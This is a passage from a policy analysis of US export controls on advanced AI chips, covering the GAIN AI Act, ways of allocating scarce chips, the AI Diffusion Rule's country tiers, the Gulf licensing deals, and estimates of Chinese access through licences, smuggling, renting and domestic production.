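Nvidia replied that there was no evidence that American buyers were failing to get high-end chips on time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* (2025). Two of its largest customers partly supported this in October 2025. Amazon's chief executive said the bottleneck was "maybe" power, and Microsoft's finance chief told investors that the company had been short of space or electricity rather than processors. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes both to argue that Congress was addressing the wrong problem. Brookings discloses that both companies are donors. Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act even though it was not short of chips, and the bill's exemption for trusted companies may explain why.

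Supply looks tighter in 2026, with TSMC's advanced lines fully booked and HBM and packaging also stretched. Chips for China need the same factory lines and kind of memory as chips for Americans, so the sponsors are right that one displaces the other when supply is this tight, but they have not shown by how much. China provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and the United States 47%, according to the American Action Forum. Even if all of that Chinese revenue had come from AI chips that Americans wanted, redirecting them would have given Americans a one-time supply increase of about 28% (13 ÷ 47).

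These figures also weaken opponents' claim that the Act would cost US companies a great deal of foreign revenue. A seller can sign the certificate and sell to China a few weeks later if there is no shortage, and during a shortage an American customer will usually buy the chips that China does not get. The seller loses most when American and Chinese customers want different products, for example when a backlog of B200s blocks the sale of H20s. The American Action Forum cites estimates that South Korean companies could gain $21 billion of sales lost by US firms, European companies $15 billion and Taiwanese companies $14 billion. Those estimates are based on American companies retreating from international markets, but the November bill would not restrict their sales in Europe, Japan or South Korea.

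Brookings has a better argument, which is that a Chinese buyer will offer less for chips if it knows an American buyer can take them at the last moment, or will put its effort into a supplier whose sales can't be interrupted. Brookings also worries that public notices would give foreign chipmakers useful information about pending deals. That objection applies more to the September version, which required disclosure of the price and quantity, than to the November version, which protects prices and customer names.

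Huawei was expected to make about 805,000 AI chips in 2025, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted, and its own plans included no chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). So a Chinese company that lost an Nvidia order in 2026 would probably have had to wait or make do with less computing power, though the delay would still give it a reason to help Huawei improve.

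Supporters can also argue that giving American buyers priority is fair, because American taxpayers have paid for chip research and, since the CHIPS Act of 2022, for new factories. But Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have also supported their parts of the supply chain with public money, so by the same argument their buyers have an equal claim to be served first with the same chips.

### Sharing out 100,000 chips

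Giving domestic buyers priority over allied ones would go much further than the GAIN AI Act. Suppose a US company has 100,000 chips to sell in a quarter. American buyers have ordered 90,000 and buyers in allied countries 40,000, so the company is 30,000 chips short. The Act would not affect how the company allocates its chips, because none of the orders comes from a country of concern.

The result depends on who the buyers are and what they can pay. Suppose large American cloud companies want 70,000 chips and would pay up to $45,000 each, while American start-ups, universities and small cloud firms want 20,000 and would pay up to $32,000. A large allied buyer, perhaps a national AI project, wants 25,000 at up to $40,000, and smaller allied buyers want 15,000 at up to $30,000. These prices are invented, but it is realistic that the largest buyers can pay the most.

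| Rule | Large US cloud firms (want 70,000) | Small US buyers (want 20,000) | Large allied buyer (wants 25,000) | Small allied buyers (want 15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price first | 70,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Domestic priority | 70,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Pro rata | 53,846 | 15,385 | 19,231 | 11,538 |
| 20% reserved for small buyers | 70,000 | 11,429 | 10,000 | 8,571 |

If the seller simply accepts the highest bids, Americans get 75,000 chips and allies 25,000. Small buyers in both groups do badly.

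Domestic priority fills all 90,000 American orders and leaves 10,000 chips for the allies, a quarter of what they wanted. Compared with the first rule, 15,000 chips move from a buyer that values them at $40,000 each to buyers that value them at $32,000, a loss of $120 million by the buyers' own valuations. The loss might be justified if start-ups and universities produce benefits that their budgets do not reflect. The allied project alone is worse off, and the chipmaker may well depend on its country for machines or memory.

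Pro rata allocation gives every buyer the same fraction of its order, 100,000 ÷ 130,000, or about 77%. It seems the fairest of these rules, but it rewards buyers for exaggerating their orders. If the allied buyers doubled their orders to 80,000 while the Americans ordered only what they needed, the allies would receive 47,059 chips, more than the 40,000 they wanted. The Americans would soon start inflating their orders too. To prevent this, the seller would have to demand large deposits or check whether each buyer had a data centre ready, and large companies can meet either requirement more easily.

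Domestic priority has a similar weakness. In the table it helps small American buyers only because American orders come to less than 100,000. If the large cloud companies raised their orders from 70,000 to 95,000, because they were growing or feared running short, American orders would reach 115,000 and the allies would get nothing. If the seller then served the highest American bidders first, small American buyers would get 5,000 chips instead of 20,000.

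### Which buyers gain from priority

This second case is closer to the actual market. The five largest US technology companies made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, and three cloud providers had 74% of the world cloud market in 2023, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). The American Action Forum notes that most advanced chips from US companies already go to the largest cloud firms, which rent computing power to start-ups and universities. Moving these smaller users up a national queue does not help them if they cannot afford the chips or have nowhere to install them.

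The November 2026 remote-access rule may have a similar effect. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that chips no longer available to Chinese companies in places like Malaysia could go to American companies instead. They would most likely go to companies that can rent thousands of chips at short notice, especially since US-headquartered buyers are also exempt from the new country licences there.

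Still, leaving the seller alone is not necessarily good for competition. Chip sellers can have reasons beyond price to prefer one customer to another. The OECD's 2025 note lists several of Nvidia's ties to its customers, including a promise to buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, a small stake in the cloud company Nebius and a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. It warns that in a shortage, control over who gets supplied becomes a "strategic lever", and that large firms may hoard chips or favour their own projects and partners. The GAIN AI Act would leave this control with the seller, since officials could not choose among American buyers.

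According to the same OECD note, however, customers look elsewhere when the leading suppliers cannot meet demand, and several smaller data-centre companies have won large orders this way. A rule that guaranteed the biggest cloud firms their chips first could weaken these smaller companies.

So far there is little sign that shortages have stopped new companies from developing AI models. The OECD's 2026 brief counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period and that companies rarely keep the lead for more than a few months. Many of these developers rent computing power instead of owning chips, but this makes them depend on a few cloud companies, some of which develop competing models. According to the OECD, the US Federal Trade Commission found that partnerships with AI developers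 give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get. The OECD thinks regulators may need to intervene where such agreements shut rivals out of computing power.

### Reserved chips and public computing

A government could help start-ups and universities directly by requiring sellers to reserve a share of each quarter's chips for small buyers. In the example, a 20% reserve, divided in proportion to orders, gives small American buyers 11,429 chips and small allied buyers 8,571. The large American cloud companies still get everything they ordered, while the allied project gets fewer chips because it is the lowest bidder for those left on the open market. To make the cloud companies give up chips too, the government would also have to cap any one buyer's share.

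A reserve also needs a definition of "small" that a large company cannot meet by setting up a subsidiary, and a ban on reselling the chips at a profit. Many small users do not need a rack of processors that they would have to power, cool and maintain. Reserving time on chips in existing data centres would probably be more useful, since users could take the time for a few weeks and then give it up.

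Publicly funded computing works in much the same way. The state buys or rents chips, and researchers and small companies apply to use them. This cannot relieve a shortage, because a public data centre that buys 5,000 chips leaves 5,000 fewer for other buyers. But many users can share each chip, and access depends on the quality of a proposal rather than the size of a budget. France's competition authority has said public supercomputers are one way to lower barriers to entry, and the OECD agrees that they can protect smaller firms from being shut out by dominant providers.

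Members of the OECD's competition committee discussed the idea in December 2025. According to the *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), participants called access to computing power "a central lever of competitive advantage" and raised investment in shared or public capacity as a possible remedy. They also wanted more openness about the terms of companies' access, and state aid that does not tie users to a single supplier.

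The OECD's 2025 note warns that public schemes can themselves favour national champions or large firms. A grant of computing time to an established AI company would do that, and a public data centre filled only with Nvidia chips would make more researchers dependent on Nvidia's software. Eligibility rules can deal with the first problem. The second is harder, because if the centre bought from a less established chipmaker, small users, who have the fewest engineers to spare, would have to rewrite their code.

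## Should allies get access by country tier or by negotiated deal?

A queue that serves domestic buyers first gives allies only what is left over. To offer allies firmer access, the United States can either sort countries into tiers and publish what each tier may buy, or negotiate terms with one government at a time. It tried tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and has since relied more on deals, especially in the Gulf.

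### Control, promotion and leverage

Between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration, the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, published an article describing three aims that a policy on AI exports can serve. Carnegie's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) later called these aims control, promotion and leverage, and used them to compare possible replacements for the rule.

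Control means keeping the largest clusters of chips, and the models trained on them, in the United States and a few close allies. A government with a data centre on its soil could steal the models inside it or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some supporters also expect that if more countries can build the most powerful models, each will feel more pressure to skip safety testing.

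Promotion means selling widely, so that other countries build on American technology before Chinese suppliers reach them. Switching cloud providers is expensive, so the first provider to win a customer has an advantage. Supporters of promotion cite commercial satellites, where US export controls may have helped foreign rivals grow.

Under a leverage approach, Washington would approve chip exports in return for concessions. These might concern technology, such as removing Chinese equipment from a network, or something unrelated, such as tariffs.

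People who disagree about these aims often disagree about timing. If AI is about to transform military and economic power, even a short lead justifies many lost sales. If the change takes decades, the lead could be worth less than the foreign markets lost to keep it. Leverage also depends on buyers being unable to get comparable chips elsewhere. According to the earlier Carnegie article, China was unlikely to export many advanced chips while it could not make enough for itself, but this might not last.

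### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, combined all three aims. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries.

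The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Ten were EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said these places had measures to prevent diversion, and that their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Buyers there could import chips without a licence or a cap if their headquarters and ultimate parent were also in the group. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

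Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were at the other end, and BIS kept its existing strict controls for them. Every other country fell into a middle group, where the limits depended on how a company bought its chips. The chip numbers below are rounded and come from dividing each limit by the TPP of one chip.

| Limit for the middle group | Total TPP | H100s | B200s |
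|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| Validated national operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| Validated national operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 | 118,700 |
| Validated national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 | 140,700 |

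Small orders needed certificates but no licence, and those above a certain size also required notice to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards the country's three-year cap. A government could double its country's cap by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. In February 2025, BIS's list of countries that had done so, in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), was still empty.

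A data-centre company could go far beyond the country cap if BIS "validated" it by approving its security and ownership in advance. Each validated national operator had its own limit in each country, and its chips did not count towards the country cap. BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A Polish or Indian operator could therefore have built a very large data centre, but not quite one at the frontier.

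Companies from the top group could apply for a broader "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world under a single authorisation. In exchange, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-group countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

An American cloud company with a million B200s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them. That is more than three times the 21,900 B200s that all the ordinary licensed buyers in Poland could have installed by the end of 2027. Large foreign cloud companies could therefore have brought chips to Poland more easily than most Polish companies could, and many Polish users would have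 ended up renting.

### What validated operators had to accept

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* contains the conditions for validated operators. They had to:

- report twice a year how many advanced chips they had in each facility
- obtain an annual security certificate from an accredited outside assessor
- stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from embargoed countries
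- disclose all but the smallest investments from those countries
- keep windows out of the server rooms, and have either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response

National operators also needed an arrangement between their own government and the United States, so the tier system depended on negotiated deals for its most generous treatment of the middle group. If either government cancelled the arrangement, BIS could withdraw the operator's status, and the operator could lose its supply because of a diplomatic dispute it had no part in.

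### The EU members in the middle group

The rule left the other 17 EU members out of the top group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists them as Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal, Luxembourg, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Most are also NATO allies of the United States.

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. In their *Joint Statement*, Virkkunen and Šefčovič, the commissioners responsible for technology and trade, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided the EU's single market. The three Baltic foreign ministers made the same point about "artificial divisions" in the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia,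 Latvia and Lithuania*.

The complaint was reasonable. A Polish company could not have avoided the rule by building in Berlin, because its headquarters would still have been in Warsaw. Unlike a German competitor, it would have needed a licence for any large order there, although BIS would have presumed in favour of granting it. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports a further fear that the restrictions would derail plans to train models on European supercomputers. The EU had placed some of these shared machines in excluded countries, including Luxembourg, Slovenia and Portugal.

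Poland asked Washington to explain its classification, according to *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*, a report by the Polish state news agency PAP. Dariusz Standerski, the deputy digital minister, conceded that the limits might not halt Polish AI development in the short term. He was probably right, because the small-order exception alone let each company buy about 1,700 H100s a year. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) points out that these purchases did not count towards the national cap. The rule's political damage in Europe was much larger than any practical effect it was likely to have in its first year.

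### An unenforced rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. BIS also told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, and the text stayed in the federal code for another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this left companies to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release itself counted as a rule. The conditions for validated operators were still in the code in August 2026.

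When BIS rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, it kept one exception, according to Morrison Foerster. The exception lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, manufacture or store such products, so a server factory can take delivery of processors without using up anyone's quota.

### The Gulf agreements

BIS had required licences for advanced chips bound for the Gulf since 2023, partly because it feared the chips would reach China. Saudi Arabia was investing in Chinese AI at the time, including $400 million in the start-up Zhipu. The Biden administration's main agreement in the region was a partnership between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, which it spent months helping to broker. It did not reach a wider agreement with the UAE's government. The delays frustrated Microsoft and the Emiratis, according to the Carnegie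 Endowment.

Trump offered far more when he visited the Gulf in May 2025. Under a preliminary agreement described by Reuters, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the country would get the rest. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones.

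Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced its own plan in the same week to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. It would start with 18,000 GB300s, a later Blackwell model than the B200.

The licences that followed were much smaller. In November 2025, six months after the announcements, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's licence covered about a third of the 100,000 chips it had expected to receive in a year.

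A licence also sets only a maximum on how many chips can be shipped. Microsoft says that by November 2025 it had accumulated chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 A100s under licences from the Biden administration. The A100 is two generations older than Blackwell. In September 2025 Microsoft had also received licences for another 60,400 A100-equivalents.

The Diffusion Rule's limits for validated operators are a fairer comparison for the Gulf deals than its country caps. At the B200's lower score, G42's 100,000 chips a year would have a combined TPP of 3.6 billion, within the 4.27 billion that the rule would have allowed a national operator at the end of 2026. A second year's purchases would have taken the company past the 2027 limit. The deals look extremely generous beside the country caps, because even at the lower score, 500,000 chips have a combined TPP of 18 billion, about 23 times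 what an ordinary middle-group country could have installed in three years.

American companies would have reached a limit too. To keep 400,000 chips in the UAE within 7% of their computing power, they would have needed a combined total of about 5.7 million similar chips worldwide. The deals therefore allowed faster growth than the tier system and let Washington ask for investment as well as security.

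### Export packages and a withdrawn draft

Negotiating each agreement separately is slow, and the American AI Exports Program is meant to standardise part of the work. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set it up. The programme is for exporting "full-stack" packages, which combine chips with models, software and other services. In October the department asked companies for their views by 28 November (Federal Register, 2025).

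The Commerce Department wants to assemble a "menu" of packages for the government to promote to allies and partners, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*. The packages must still comply with export controls. Several US agencies and a new World Bank fund have started programmes to help developing countries pay for American AI technology, as MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* reports. This is promotion in Carnegie's sense, and it helps most where a buyer is short of money. A French or Japanese company that can already pay for its chips gains little from it, especially if it wants to combine them with its own software.

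In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered a rule that would have covered all countries, including close allies. It would have made exports of 200,000 chips or more conditional on foreign investment in US data centres or on security guarantees, according to *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026). The department sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration.

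Few buyers would have reached that threshold. 200,000 B200s would have been more than the Diffusion Rule allowed any single national operator in the middle group. But France, Japan and the other top-group countries had faced no cap under that rule. The draft would have been stricter for them, and it would have affected the national projects that allied governments care about most.

### Which terms can buyers plan around?

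A data centre takes years to plan, so a buyer needs to know how many chips it can get and when. The Diffusion Rule set out limits up to 2027, and a company could work out which ones applied to it from the location of its headquarters, the site of the data centre and the size of its order. A Portuguese company might have disliked its limits, but it could find out what they were without its government's help.

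The country cap was less predictable for individual companies. One order for 10,000 B200s would have used almost half of Portugal's three-year allocation, leaving later applicants to share the rest. BIS required a firm purchase order with each application, which would have discouraged companies from reserving part of the cap for chips they might never buy.

Negotiated access depends on officials' time. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2025 that a strategy based on bilateral deals would involve dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the State and Commerce departments could handle. G42 and Humain waited six months for their licences even with the president's personal backing, which supports this concern. A smaller country without a large sum to invest would probably wait longer.

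The Diffusion Rule lasted only four months before the next administration abandoned it. Published tiers are easier to plan around only if buyers expect them to survive an election. A signed agreement may be slightly more durable, because a president is more likely to honour a deal he negotiated himself, though his successor may not feel the same commitment to it.

### Do tiers or deals prevent more diversion?

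The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement would have helped BIS see where chips went, which matters because smugglers can move. BIS restricted exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling then appeared in South-East Asia. Carnegie predicted that if Washington only added new hotspots to a list, smuggling would shift again, perhaps to India, another part of Asia or Latin America. The November 2026 rule added four South-East Asian countries and Brazil. Their inclusion does not prove that smugglers had moved to all five, but BIS is now extending a list much as Carnegie expected.

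The small-order exception was the weak point of the tier system. A smuggler could have set up several companies and bought up to 1,700 H100s a year through each. Thirty such companies could have bought more chips in one year than the country's cap allowed in three. Carnegie proposed lowering the limit to about 300 H100-equivalents and then doubling it annually for three years. The limit would have started much lower but ended at 2,400, above the 1,700 that Carnegie considered too generous. The increase makes sense if each generation of chips is much faster and frontier clusters keep growing, though smugglers would benefit too.

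In large deals, the host government is a greater concern than physical smuggling. Inspectors can count 35,000 chips on a known campus far more easily than they can trace the same number through dozens of small importers, but the host government could give Chinese companies access to the computing power or allow them to steal models. The conditions therefore need to cover ownership, staff and customers as well as missing chips. The Diffusion Rule set demanding, public requirements for validated operators on all of these. With a negotiated licence, other allies have to trust that Washington asked for as much.

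### Bargaining power

Deals are most justified when the United States wants something specific that only a foreign government can provide. The UAE, for example, can decide whether its state-backed companies invest in Chinese chipmakers. Carnegie prefers tiers overall, but it recommends demanding that Gulf states end such investments in return for American chips. A fixed cap available to every country in the middle group would have given the UAE much less reason to agree.

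Negotiating deals is difficult because officials must judge what the chips are worth to the other side. If they ask too little, they give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, such as Carnegie's example of a promise to buy more American soybeans. If they ask too much, the buyer may refuse and look for another supplier. Much of the United States' bargaining power is also temporary, because it cannot easily take back chips that a country has installed, although it can refuse to supply the next generation.

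Close allies have more bargaining power than the Gulf states because the United States needs their cooperation. The Netherlands and Japan could respond to tough terms by refusing to further limit their sales of chipmaking equipment to China, or by relaxing existing limits. American cloud companies also need electricity from countries such as Canada, Norway and Australia to expand as fast as they want. Washington would therefore risk a lot by making these countries bargain for chips, and only very large investments in return would justify the risk.

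A tier system can also provide some leverage. The Diffusion Rule offered to double a country's chip cap in return for assurances, but it set out no way for a country to move into the top tier. Carnegie suggests stating openly that countries can move up, while leaving the exact conditions to negotiation. That would give a country like India a reason to tighten its own controls without making every purchase depend on a new agreement.

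### Which approach causes more resentment?

Tiers offend the countries just below the top group. India, Israel and the excluded European countries all complained about the Diffusion Rule, and a public list made the insult hard to ignore. BIS increased the resentment by giving general criteria from which Poland could not tell what it would have to change. Carnegie considers the whole EU, Switzerland, Iceland and Israel suitable for the top group because they pose little smuggling risk and are important markets for American cloud companies. Moving the 17 excluded EU members into that group would have removed the objection about the single market with little loss of security.

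Deals can avoid a public ranking, but every government can see what its neighbours received. If the UAE obtains hundreds of thousands of chips by promising investment, an ally that has spent years enforcing controls on China may conclude that money counts for more than cooperation. Asking for investment also weakens the security argument for the controls. A data centre in Texas does not stop chips from being diverted from a data centre in Europe, so an ally told to pay for one would have good reason to see the investment as the price of a licence rather than a security measure.

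For close allies, a broad top group with published conditions therefore seems better than negotiated access. It requires little work from officials and doesn't risk the cooperation that US controls on China require. Deals are more useful with countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which want very large numbers of chips and have Chinese ties that Washington wants them to cut. India falls somewhere in between, since Carnegie expected it to reach its cap quickly and recommended a higher cap from the start, with further increases negotiated.

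## How far do the controls hold China back, and what do they cost?

Washington limits even friendly countries' chip purchases, partly to stop the chips from reaching China. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far the controls hold China back. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the American research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates the effect up to 2030. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms.

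### Rhodium's two scenarios

In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent US computing power through the large American cloud companies. The US lead peaks at 7 times in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 times if Chinese chipmakers fail to expand production, or 3 times if they succeed.

In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. This doubles the US lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead is 17 times if Chinese production grows weakly and 5 times if it grows strongly.

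The table converts the ratios to amounts to make them easier to compare. US computing power in 2030 is set at 100 units and assumed to be the same in every case.

| Policy | Chinese firms' computing power, weak chip growth | Chinese firms' computing power, strong chip growth |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through US cloud companies | 20 units (US lead 5 times) | 33 units (3 times) |
| Strict enforcement | 6 units (17 times) | 20 units (5 times) |

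Strong growth in Chinese chip production adds 13 or 14 units under either policy. It changes the ratio much more under strict enforcement because Chinese firms then have little other computing power. It also matters more in 2030 than in 2027, since new factories take years to build and their output accumulates. In 2027, Chinese firms' computing power still depends mainly on how many American chips they can buy, smuggle or rent.

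A common objection is that strict controls push China to make its own chips, but by the table's figures, this would leave the United States with a smaller lead than allowing renting only if Chinese output rose beyond Rhodium's optimistic case. If strict enforcement turned weak growth in Chinese production into strong growth, the US lead would be 5 times, the same as if Washington had allowed renting and Chinese production had stayed weak. The United States would have given up the revenue without gaining a larger lead.

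The ratio leaves out American companies' data centres abroad, and a chip in Texas that a Chinese firm rents would count for both countries. Computing power is also only one of the things that determine how good a country's models are.

Rhodium does not expect either scenario to happen in full. It thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will probably keep Trump from committing to either, while Beijing keeps pursuing self-reliance. It also argues that any coherent policy has to close off smuggling and unregulated renting first. Chinese firms would have little reason to rent from supervised American companies if they could get the same chips elsewhere without supervision.

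### Licensed sales

The US tightened controls on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed that decision within months and agreed in December to allow sales of the H200, according to AI Frontiers. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 15,832, the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four are on the US Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some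 approved buyers were added only after they had their licences.

Far fewer chips may have reached China than the United States approved. The entries in the U.S. records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved.

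In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). This part of Rhodium's strict scenario has therefore happened, but because of a company decision that Nvidia could reverse.

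### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Estimates of smuggling are much less certain because nobody records it directly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, infers it partly from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this difference arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia.

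That explains the discrepancy but does not show that the servers contain restricted chips, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The price is better evidence, since servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, this comes to about 220,000 chips.

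They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about 750,000 Blackwell-generation chips. The larger figure may include earlier years and routes that these statistics do not show, such as re-exports from the United States, which they believe are the largest source. It also relies on private data that outsiders cannot check. The public evidence supports smuggling of hundreds of thousands of chips, but not a precise total.

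Megaspeed is the best-known case of suspected diversion. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. In its notice, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not say in the notice that anyone has proved a diversion, or which chips reached whom. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba denies that Apex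 ever diverted restricted chips and says it will challenge the listing.

BIS will, by default, refuse any licence to supply them. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Singaporean and US investigations are continuing. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. House Democrats have asked whether officials halted the inquiry in the meantime, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A network of traders could move many chips in 17 months, so Rhodium's strict scenario would require much faster enforcement.

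### Renting abroad

Chinese firms may have gained more computing power by renting it from foreign clouds than through smuggling or licensed sales. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to them at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

That forecast is from October, before the new remote-access rule. If suppliers obey the rule and BIS grants few licences, Chinese firms will fall far short of the forecast. To rent 2.8 million H100s without a licence, they would need about 3,700 unconnected data centres, each just under the limit of 758 chips. This largely explains why Rhodium's strict scenario has such a strong effect as early as 2027.

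However, the rule applies only to data centres outside the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. On 12 November a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with smuggling, remote access and the US subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### Chinese chip production

Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which US and allied equipment controls have kept at the 7-nanometre generation. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a scenario in which Huawei still expands very quickly, making 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei would then produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

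In CFR's projection, Huawei's share falls because Nvidia grows even faster. If Huawei makes five times as many chips but its share drops from 5% to 2%, Nvidia's output must grow at least 12-fold in two years. That would be hard to achieve while TSMC's advanced lines are fully booked. If Nvidia's output only quadrupled and Huawei's chips got no better, Huawei's share would rise slightly, to about 6%. That share would still be small, but the claim that Huawei is falling further behind depends as much on Nvidia's growth as on Huawei's difficulties.

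The gap between individual chips is also large. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR still performs worse than the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

China's second problem is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In late 2025, industry analysts expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it could import more HBM, according to AI Frontiers. To reach the optimistic end of Rhodium's range, China would therefore need more usable 7-nanometre wafers and its own supply of HBM, rather than just more factories for ordinary chips.

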